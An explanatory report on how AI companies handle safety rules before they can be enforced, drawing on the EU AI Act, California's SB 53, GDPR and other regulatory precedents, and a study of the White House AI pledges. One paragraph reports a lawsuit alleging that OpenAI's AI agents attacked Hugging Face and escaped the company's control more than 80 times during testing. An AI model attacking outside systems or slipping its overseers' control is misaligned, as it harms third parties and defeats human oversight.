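# How AI companies behave when safety rules bind before anyone can enforce them

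## When a safety rule binds but cannot be enforced

On 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act began imposing duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine those companies only on 2 August 2026. During the year in between, the Commission could not punish a company for breaking these rules.

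An enforcement gap is a period in which a pledge or law applies to a company but no authority can, or does, penalise a breach. These gaps are common in AI governance. Governments collected safety pledges from AI companies in 2023 and 2024 with no penalty attached, and legislatures have since passed laws that start to apply months or years later. Companies' behaviour in these gaps is some of the best evidence of how they treat safety rules when they have little or no fear of a fine.

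The EU's rules were legally binding during the gap year. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for AI companies (which the Act calls "providers"), wrote that the lack of enforcement "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations". Every provider had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, also had to test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

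Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) called the year a "grace period", and the European Commission encouraged that view a little. The Code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission told companies that signed it that if they do not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act".

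### Four kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | What a company faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A public promise with no legal penalty attached | The pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 |
| Law in force without enforcement powers | A legal duty, and no authority that can punish a breach | The EU's duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 to August 2026 |
| Law that an authority can enforce but has not | A legal duty and a possible penalty, with no precedent to show how likely the penalty is | The same duties from 2 August 2026 until the Commission's first fine |
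| Law adopted but not yet in force | A known future duty that nobody can breach yet | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems |

The high-risk rules fit the definition only loosely, since a duty that does not yet apply cannot bind anyone. The table includes them because companies still have to decide whether to prepare. EU lawyers would say that the whole Act is "in force" and that its chapters "apply" from different dates, but the date of application is the one that matters to a company. Legislators can also move these dates. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, as amended, now applies the high-risk rules to some systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028.

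One rule can pass through several of these stages, as the EU's duties for general-purpose models did. Those duties are unusually useful to study because the companies and the legal text stayed mostly the same while the Commission's powers changed.

### Four responses and the traces they leave

Early compliance means doing what a rule requires before anyone can penalise a breach. Dates show whether a provider did this. For example, a provider that releases a model in November 2025 and publishes its training-data summary the same day has complied about nine months before it could be fined. Archived copies of the page help confirm what the summary said at the time, because a company can rewrite a document without changing the date at the top.

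Deferral means leaving a duty undone until enforcement begins or is close. One late document is weak evidence of deferral, but when many companies defer, their publication dates cluster around the start of enforcement, even for models that had been on sale for months. Dates can also cluster because companies need the time. The Commission accepted in its guidelines that providers "may need time to adapt their policies and procedures", and a team working as fast as it can on an unfamiliar task may also finish just before enforcement begins. The difficulty of the task helps to distinguish deferral from a real need for time, because a year's delay on a short public summary looks more like a choice than a year's delay on a new testing programme.

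In reinterpretation, a company claims to comply with a rule but reads it as requiring less than its text appears to. The company may publish the required document on time, so detecting reinterpretation means comparing the document with the legal text item by item, not just checking its date. The AI Act leaves some room for this. It requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data, and companies can still provide little detail when they fill in the AI Office's template.

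A company can also interpret the rules' scope in its own favour. If it treats a new release as an update of an old model, it can claim the 2027 deadline instead of complying at launch. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advised providers to confirm which of their models get the later date and to document the basis for their analysis. Until the Commission or a court rules on the point, outsiders can only argue about whether a given reading is evasive or just favourable.

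Revision means changing the written commitment so that the company's conduct no longer breaches it. A company can revise only a text it controls, such as a pledge or a safety framework (its published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models). The evidence is a change in wording between two dated versions. The timing matters as much as the wording, because a company that drops a promise shortly before it would have broken it invites a different conclusion from one that replaces a test after learning that it measured the wrong thing.

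California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, lets the state seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that revises its framework therefore changes part of its legal duty.

These labels work better for a company's handling of a single duty than for the company as a whole. A provider might publish its copyright policy early, defer its training-data summary and read its testing duties narrowly, all in the same month.

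### What the public record can miss

Finding no public evidence that a company did something is weak evidence that it did not, because much of the EU's safety paperwork is confidential by design. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs providers to a secure platform for notifications of systemic-risk models, serious-incident reports, safety frameworks and the reports that accompany individual models. The AI Office also received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them during the gap year, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. An outsider who cannot find a safety report for a model therefore cannot tell whether the company filed one. The training-data summary is an exception, because companies must publish it. If a thorough search finds no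 summary for a model released after 2 August 2025, the company has probably not complied.

A company's published policies can also make it look safer than it is. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure conditions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit is only weeks old, and these are still allegations. If they are true, anyone who graded OpenAI on its published policies would have graded it too high.

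A harder problem arises when a company's conduct matches the rule exactly. Some developers published system cards, documents that report a model's tests and safeguards, before any law required them. When a law then requires something similar, those companies comply from the first day without changing anything. This is fairly likely because of how officials write such rules. More than 1,400 participants, including industry, took part in the process that produced the Code of Practice, and a code produced this way will probably include much of what companies already do.

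To credit the rule with a practice, we would want to see that the practice was absent before the rule and present afterwards, ideally at companies the rule covers and not at similar companies it does not cover. The baseline also has to predate companies' preparations for the rule. If a company started preparing when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a baseline of August 2025 would make it look as if the company had always behaved that way.

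### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let C be the cost that waiting avoids, q the chance that the rule survives until an authority can enforce it, p the chance that an authority later punishes a breach committed in the gap, F the penalty, and R the loss of trust or business that waiting causes. The company gains by waiting if

C > q·p·F + R

C is often smaller than the full cost of complying. A company that must eventually publish a training-data summary gains only from the delay, perhaps saving some staff time and having a year in which competitors learn less about its data. But a company that skips a required pre-release test avoids the whole cost of testing.

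The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is $1.5 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If q is 1 and p is 1%, the expected penalties are $15 million in the EU and $10,000 in California. The value of p is a guess, chosen for easy arithmetic.

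If waiting would save the company $5 million without losing any trust, it should comply with the EU rule and ignore the Californian one. Ignoring the EU rule would be cheaper only if the probability of punishment, p, fell below a third of one per cent. In California, ignoring the rule is cheaper for a single violation whatever the value of p, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. At p = 1%, the state would need more than 500 separate violations before complying became cheaper. An analysis for the California Assembly lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes to the bill. At the same p, the higher maximum would have raised the expected penalty for one violation to $100,000, still far less than the $5 million saved by waiting.

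The fine can be a larger share of turnover for small firms because the €15 million alternative exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle face a fine worth 30% of it.

These figures are all maximums. Before fining a provider, the Commission has to find that it acted intentionally or negligently, and it must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and give credit for commitments under the Code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. If the $50 billion company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, three months without EU sales would cost it $2.5 billion, more than the largest possible fine.

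Reasonable people would disagree most about the value of p. In its guidelines, the Commission promised to fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026. On a natural reading, a company that repairs a breach in July 2026 has little to fear. That reading puts p near zero for any breach a company can repair, and implies that repairs will bunch just before the deadline.

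The position is less clear for breaches that cannot be repaired, such as a missed test before release. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a five-year limit for imposing a fine, which runs from the conduct or, for a continuing breach, from the date it stops. The regulation has no specific provision for breaches that ended before the Commission had its powers, so their status remains open.

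The AI Office's limited resources also lower p. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small. It also notes that the Commission's early proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, produced no fines in the first year. The AI Office calls dialogue its "first tool of choice".

The AI Office has, however, opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Office a formal alert. The Future of Life Institute explains that the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

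The best reason to keep p above zero is probably the request for information, a formal demand for documents that the AI Office has been able to make since August 2026. An incomplete or misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine. A company that wrote no documentation during the gap may have nothing adequate to send, which would be a new breach that the Commission can punish.

The EU's high-risk rules show why q matters. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of them from August 2026 to December 2027 but left the date for general-purpose models unchanged. A company that had put off its high-risk work gained sixteen months, while one that had put off its general-purpose work gained no time and could not have been sure of the outcome while the amendment was being negotiated. If q is 0.5, the expected EU penalty in the example drops to $7.5 million, and complying early is still the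 better choice. If q is 0.3, the expected penalty drops to $4.5 million, and waiting is better.

R was not zero in the gap year either. The Commission promised "increased trust" to providers that follow the Code and warned the others to expect more requests for information. Business customers who build on a model also need its documentation for their own products, and they can buy from another provider if they don't get it.

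### What the model leaves out

The inequality assumes that a company acts as one decision-maker concerned only with money, but AI companies employ many people with strong views about AI risk. Staff who believe that a test matters may run it whatever the expected fine. If managers cancel the test, staff may quit or go to a regulator, and going to a regulator raises p. Some investors can press for an earlier release, while others, especially before a stock market listing, can press the company to avoid unexplained legal exposure.

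Even when a safety rule cannot be enforced, a company can be sued under older laws. California's case against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which predate any AI safety rule. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. On that theory, even a voluntary pledge carries some legal risk, because a company that makes a public safety promise and then ignores it may have misled its customers. That risk can deter companies from breaking their pledges, but it can also deter them from making pledges or encourage them to write vaguer ones.

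Companies also act with the next law in mind. Visible good conduct during a gap can help persuade legislators that a stricter rule is unnecessary, and C, F and R do not include this benefit. Supporting a mild law can serve the same purpose. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, backed SB 53. It may have thought the bill was good policy, preferred it to something harsher, or expected it to cost competitors more than itself. Its public support is consistent with all three motives.

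## What companies did in earlier gaps: privacy, hiring, chemicals and food labels

Enforcement gaps existed long before AI regulation, and researchers have measured what companies did during them in a few industries. The best data come from European websites facing a new privacy law. Other useful studies cover New York employers that use hiring software, American chemical makers that adopted a voluntary code, and American food labels.

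### Websites before and after the GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, in April 2016, and the law took effect on 25 May 2018, giving companies two years' notice. Regulators could then fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. But they did not fine websites over cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a visitor, until December 2020, which gave companies a second, unannounced gap.

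Degeling, Utz and colleagues found in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) that half of Europe's popular websites changed their privacy policies in the month before the deadline. They tracked the 500 most visited sites in each of the 28 EU member states, 6,759 sites in all, from January to October 2018, and looked up older policies in the Internet Archive. Among the far fewer sites whose older policies the Archive had saved, more than 60% had made no change in 2016 or 2017, and 15% made none between the law's adoption and the deadline. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in the month after the deadline.

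In the rush, sites mostly changed what they told visitors and left their tracking as it was. The average privacy policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, and the share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46% to 62%. But the average site used 3.5 outside tracking services in January 2018, and Degeling and colleagues saw no significant change by June. They also found little sign that companies had left their policies until last because they were reorganising their data first. Only 37 sites had started to wait for a visitor's explicit consent before tracking.

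Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 sites through a French internet connection before and after the deadline. They counted each site's technology vendors, the outside companies whose code a site loads to sell ads, measure its audience or show videos. The average site used 14.5 vendors on 23 and 24 May and 12.4 a week after the deadline, a fall of 15%. Three quarters of that fall had come by the next scan, on 25 to 28 May.

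This is one of the clearest cases of deferral on the public record. A site can drop a vendor by removing some code, so sites did not need two years to do it. They also had a financial reason to wait. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that ad prices fall by about half without cookie identifiers, so delaying kept revenue higher.

The fall had reversed by December 2018, when the average site used 14.9 vendors, slightly more than before the law. Only the number of advertising vendors stayed lower. Sites had cut it by 24% in the first week, and at the end of the year it was still 6% below its starting point. Regulators had criticised advertising vendors more than any others but had not yet fined a site for using them.

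The timing helps to explain why Degeling and colleagues saw no change in tracking. They compared January with June, and by June sites had begun to add vendors back, in an industry that was growing anyway. Some of the rebound may also be that growth continuing. Vendor use had risen by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected sites to show what would have happened without the law.

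*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) does have a comparison group. Among publishers affected by the law, the average number of trackers rose from 16.6 in the year before it to 22.8 in the period up to December 2019. In the comparison group, it rose from 9.3 to 19.4. Tracking grew under the GDPR, but by about four fewer trackers per publisher than in the comparison group. I would treat that difference with caution, because the comparison group started much lower and may have been catching up regardless.

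*SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, found that several before-and-after studies showed an immediate drop in third-party tracking technology but no significant drop in the long run. The GDPR probably slowed the growth of tracking without reversing it.

In December 2020, more than two years after the GDPR took effect, the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) concludes that regulators' guidance and enforcement were pivotal in getting sites to comply, and that CNIL's action also changed sites outside France. One regulator can apparently influence companies it has not fined.

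### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell candidates so and to publish a yearly independent audit of how candidates of different sexes and races fare. The city passed the law in late 2021 and twice postponed it while officials wrote the detailed rules. According to CIO Dive, enforcement was to begin on 5 July 2023. The final rules came out only that April, so employers had a reasonable excuse for waiting for them.

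Few employers published anything once enforcement began. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time.

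Outsiders cannot know how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no public audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the company ignored the law or was never covered by it.

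Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of them were surely right. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

Publishing an audit also carried a legal risk. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives potential plaintiffs evidence against it. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

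Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, or employers may have withheld poor results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail the 0.8 test, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but Wright and colleagues could not establish why. In the decision model, the costs a company avoids by waiting can include the lawsuits that an honest disclosure would invite.

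The number of audits grew slowly. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also noticed employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost the earlier results.

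The city had enforcement powers throughout this period but barely used them, so employers that expected little enforcement in 2023 were right for at least two years. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

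Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even with no enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The law changed what these employers did, but to an outsider they look the same as employers that ignored it.

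### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, created Responsible Care, a voluntary pledge with no outside checks. A 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to work on reducing pollution but could choose their own targets. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

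King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Large factories pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so the raw totals would have been misleading. They therefore calculated, for each factory and year:

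relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the factory's size and sector

They then put the result on a common scale and averaged it across each firm's factories. A positive score means a firm pollutes more than its peers.

Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. King and Lenox also found that, relative to their sectors, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members were still improving.

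The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time (a fixed-effects model), the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak here because most members joined at the start, and only the few that joined or left later could affect the result. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the outset. The data cover only toxic releases, so they would not show whether members had become better at preventing accidents, which people feared after Bhopal.

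Later estimates were harsher. Using records up to 2001 and correcting for firms' choice of whether to join, economists estimated that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Those years all predate the programme's move to outside certification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited this research with a direct role in improving the programme. King also writes there that successful programmes tend to have outside pressure behind them and third parties checking the results.

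The nuclear industry had both. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with making US reactors safer. The institute could pass its inspection results to the federal nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator shut a plant down. A trade association has trouble making such a threat alone, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

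### Food labels that few people checked

In the hiring case, most of the documents were missing. American food companies do print nutrition labels, but the numbers were not always accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

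The 48% figure covers two vitamins in one year. It does not show whether companies cheated or measured badly, or how often they got calories and fat wrong. No one can say whether labels became less accurate after the testing stopped, because finding out would have required that testing.

Private lawsuits filled only part of the gap. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a wrong label, but competitors can, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. Consumer groups have brought cases under state law, but Shen and colleagues judge that these expensive suits did little to make labels more reliable overall.

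### Three explanations

Economists usually start with deterrence. The previous section's decision model, which weighs the gain from waiting against the expected penalty, is a version of Gary Becker's in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker pointed out that a government can save money on policing by raising the fine, since a large penalty with a small chance of detection can deter as well as a small penalty with a large chance.

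The GDPR was close to a test of that idea, because its maximum fines were very large and there were few early cases. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. This would make sense if companies were weighing the size of the fine by the chance of getting one, as in Becker's model. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site that earns little in Europe risks a lot to keep a small amount of business. The later rebound in vendor use also fits the model if companies overestimated the risk in May 2018 and lowered their estimates as months passed without a fine. On this view, a large penalty produces a burst of compliance at the deadline, but a regulator then has to punish somebody to sustain it.

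Chemical companies created a code that no law required, which deterrence does not explain. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett suggested that companies do this to head off stricter laws. Campaigning for a new law takes time and money, so if an industry improves enough by itself, citizens may no longer find the remaining problem worth a campaign. The industry then ends up with a milder rule than it would have faced. Maxwell and his colleagues found that US companies cut toxic releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups and a campaign was therefore more likely.

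Nash, writing for the US National Academies, likewise observed that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett predict real improvements, but King and Lenox found that firms that joined Responsible Care improved no more than other firms. Both can be true if the threat of regulation pushed the whole industry to clean up, while membership mainly improved a company's image. In that case, voluntary effort should be strongest while legislators are still deciding and should weaken when the threat passes.

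The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how, more slowly, companies' own practices come to define what a law means. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but was vague about what an employer had to do. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) describes how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies. These showed that employers were responding to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired. Other employers copied these structures, and in later work Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment.

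Similarly, Johnson and colleagues write that, without enforcement, the industry set its own norms for complying with the GDPR on cookies. Most sites that asked for consent offered an easy "OK" button and hid the alternative behind "More Options", and many loaded trackers before the visitor clicked anything. New York's officials, who found one problem where the comptroller's staff found 17, also seem to have accepted companies' documents largely without question. If Edelman is right, a gap matters even when a regulator eventually gets its powers, because by then it has to argue against an established way of complying. CNIL's success with cookie banners suggests that a regulator can still win that argument.

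*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, tests when a promise to self-regulate leads to real changes, using data on US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Enforcement gaps usually remove the threat, but they also remove the inspections that helped.

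### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The GDPR covered millions of websites, so the operator of any one site could reasonably expect to escape notice. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and regulators and journalists know all of them by name. That should make each company more careful than the average website operator. The nuclear industry may be closer to AI in its number of companies, but King and Lenox note that regulation had softened competition between nuclear operators. AI companies compete fiercely, and one that spends time on a safety test can lose ground to a rival.

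King and Lenox compared about 1,500 firms and still had trouble separating the effect of membership from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Ten AI developers are too few for that sort of statistical comparison, so the evidence has to come from following individual companies and documents over time.

AI products also change much faster. A website that tracked visitors illegally in 2018 was probably still doing it when CNIL started issuing fines. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so it can release one without a required test and withdraw it before any authority has the power to act. The pattern of compliance at the deadline followed by a slow rebound may never appear in a single model and would have to be tracked across successive releases.

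The biggest difference between these cases and AI is in what outsiders can check. Anyone can load a web page and count its trackers, as both the researchers and CNIL did. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice. King and Lenox relied on companies' own emissions reports, but a separate federal law required those reports and set their format. For AI, the main evidence is often a document that the company wrote about itself, sometimes judged against a standard that the company also wrote. Shen and colleagues explain that testing the model is a poor substitute, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and questioning it cannot establish whether people consented to its training on their data. They also point out that an accurate account of training data can help copyright holders sue, so AI developers have the same reason to stay vague that New York's employers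 had to keep their audits private.

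## The White House pledges, 2023 to 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models, guard them against theft and tell the public about their risks. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the same pledges that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

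### Eight promises and no deadline

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. In the two on safety, companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to look for dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. In the two on security, they promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

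The remaining four pledges are meant to earn public trust. Companies promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and audio, and to publish reports on what their models can do and how they tested them. They also promised to research harms to society, such as bias, and to support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Companies took on these commitments "immediately", but the text sets no deadline for completing any of them. Companies did not have to report on their progress, nobody had the job of checking it, and there was no penalty for failure. Consumer law still applied. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, had complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.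 EPIC accused OpenAI of poor testing and of disclosing too little about its training data.

The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model weaker than GPT-4 without breaking those commitments. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, the commitments covered only models more powerful than any other on the market.

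Officials changed the pledge for the September signers, most of which were not competing to build the most powerful models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied it to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. The new text was looser in another way: companies had to test for each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

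### Turning vague promises into a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of what the companies did next. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

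The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation the scoring took. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is too vague to score yes or no. Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether a company named such a team, and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's teams, for example, assessed products before launch. OpenAI's board had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the company failed because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team, though another reasonable reader might have given it the point.

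Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76% of them. All four then settled the rest together. They attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording, which presumably also made it hard for the companies to work out what they had promised.

### Who scored well, and on what

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the version published at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. Its abstract gives 54%, and the conference's web page gives 52%.

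| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

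Some of these averages are misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or audio, so they automatically got full points for marking such content. Without those points, the overall average is about 50%.

The average score for model weight security has a similar problem. The study's results section gives it as 23% instead of 17%, because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points on the grounds that, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The 17% figure counts Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero. No company that develops frontier models got full marks.

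The score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is too harsh. Companies promised either to set up a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, or to add AI systems to one they already had. The researchers scored the two options separately, so a company that did only one got half marks despite keeping its promise. Eight of the 16 signers did at least one and so kept the promise as written.

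The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The September signers had two months less to publish anything, but both groups had more than 15 months, so the shorter time explains little of the difference. Most of the automatic points for image and audio marking went to September signers, and excluding those points widens the gap from 24 points to about 30.

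I doubt that signing early explains much of the July signers' higher scores. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Forum membership itself earned companies up to two of the 30 points, because the researchers counted it as a way of sharing information. But two points are less than 7% of the total, and members averaged 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. The biggest developers probably scored higher mainly because they had more staff working on safety and already published more.

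### What companies disclosed and what they did

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have scored zero for work it did. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not make clear whether they covered the kinds of risk in the pledge. Security is the hardest area to judge from public evidence, because publishing details of how a company protects its model weights may help someone steal them.

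The study could also give a company too much credit. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review on the first anniversary of the July pledges, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the release party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. The study gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, based on documents about a later model, o1. Both accounts can be true, because the pledge did not specify how long a company should test a model, and a published list of tests does not show whether staff had time to act on the results.

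The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show what the pledges caused. Its search for evidence began in January 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. OpenAI earned points for a bug bounty launched that April. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in an industry task force, based on a source from 2019. When the pledges were new, the law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would already be red-teaming their models and that several already published some information about them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

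The study scored only companies that signed, so it also cannot separate the effects of the pledges from those of other things governments asked of AI companies in these 18 months. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and companies made another safety pledge in Seoul in May 2024.

A good reply to the complaint that the study measures only disclosure is that companies had promised to disclose. The sixth commitment is to publish reports on new models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues treat it as the only commitment to publish anything, but the first also says that companies will publicly disclose "their red-teaming and safety procedures". These two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators. For those ten, a company that published nothing about a model covered by the pledge had broken its promise, whatever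 it did in private.

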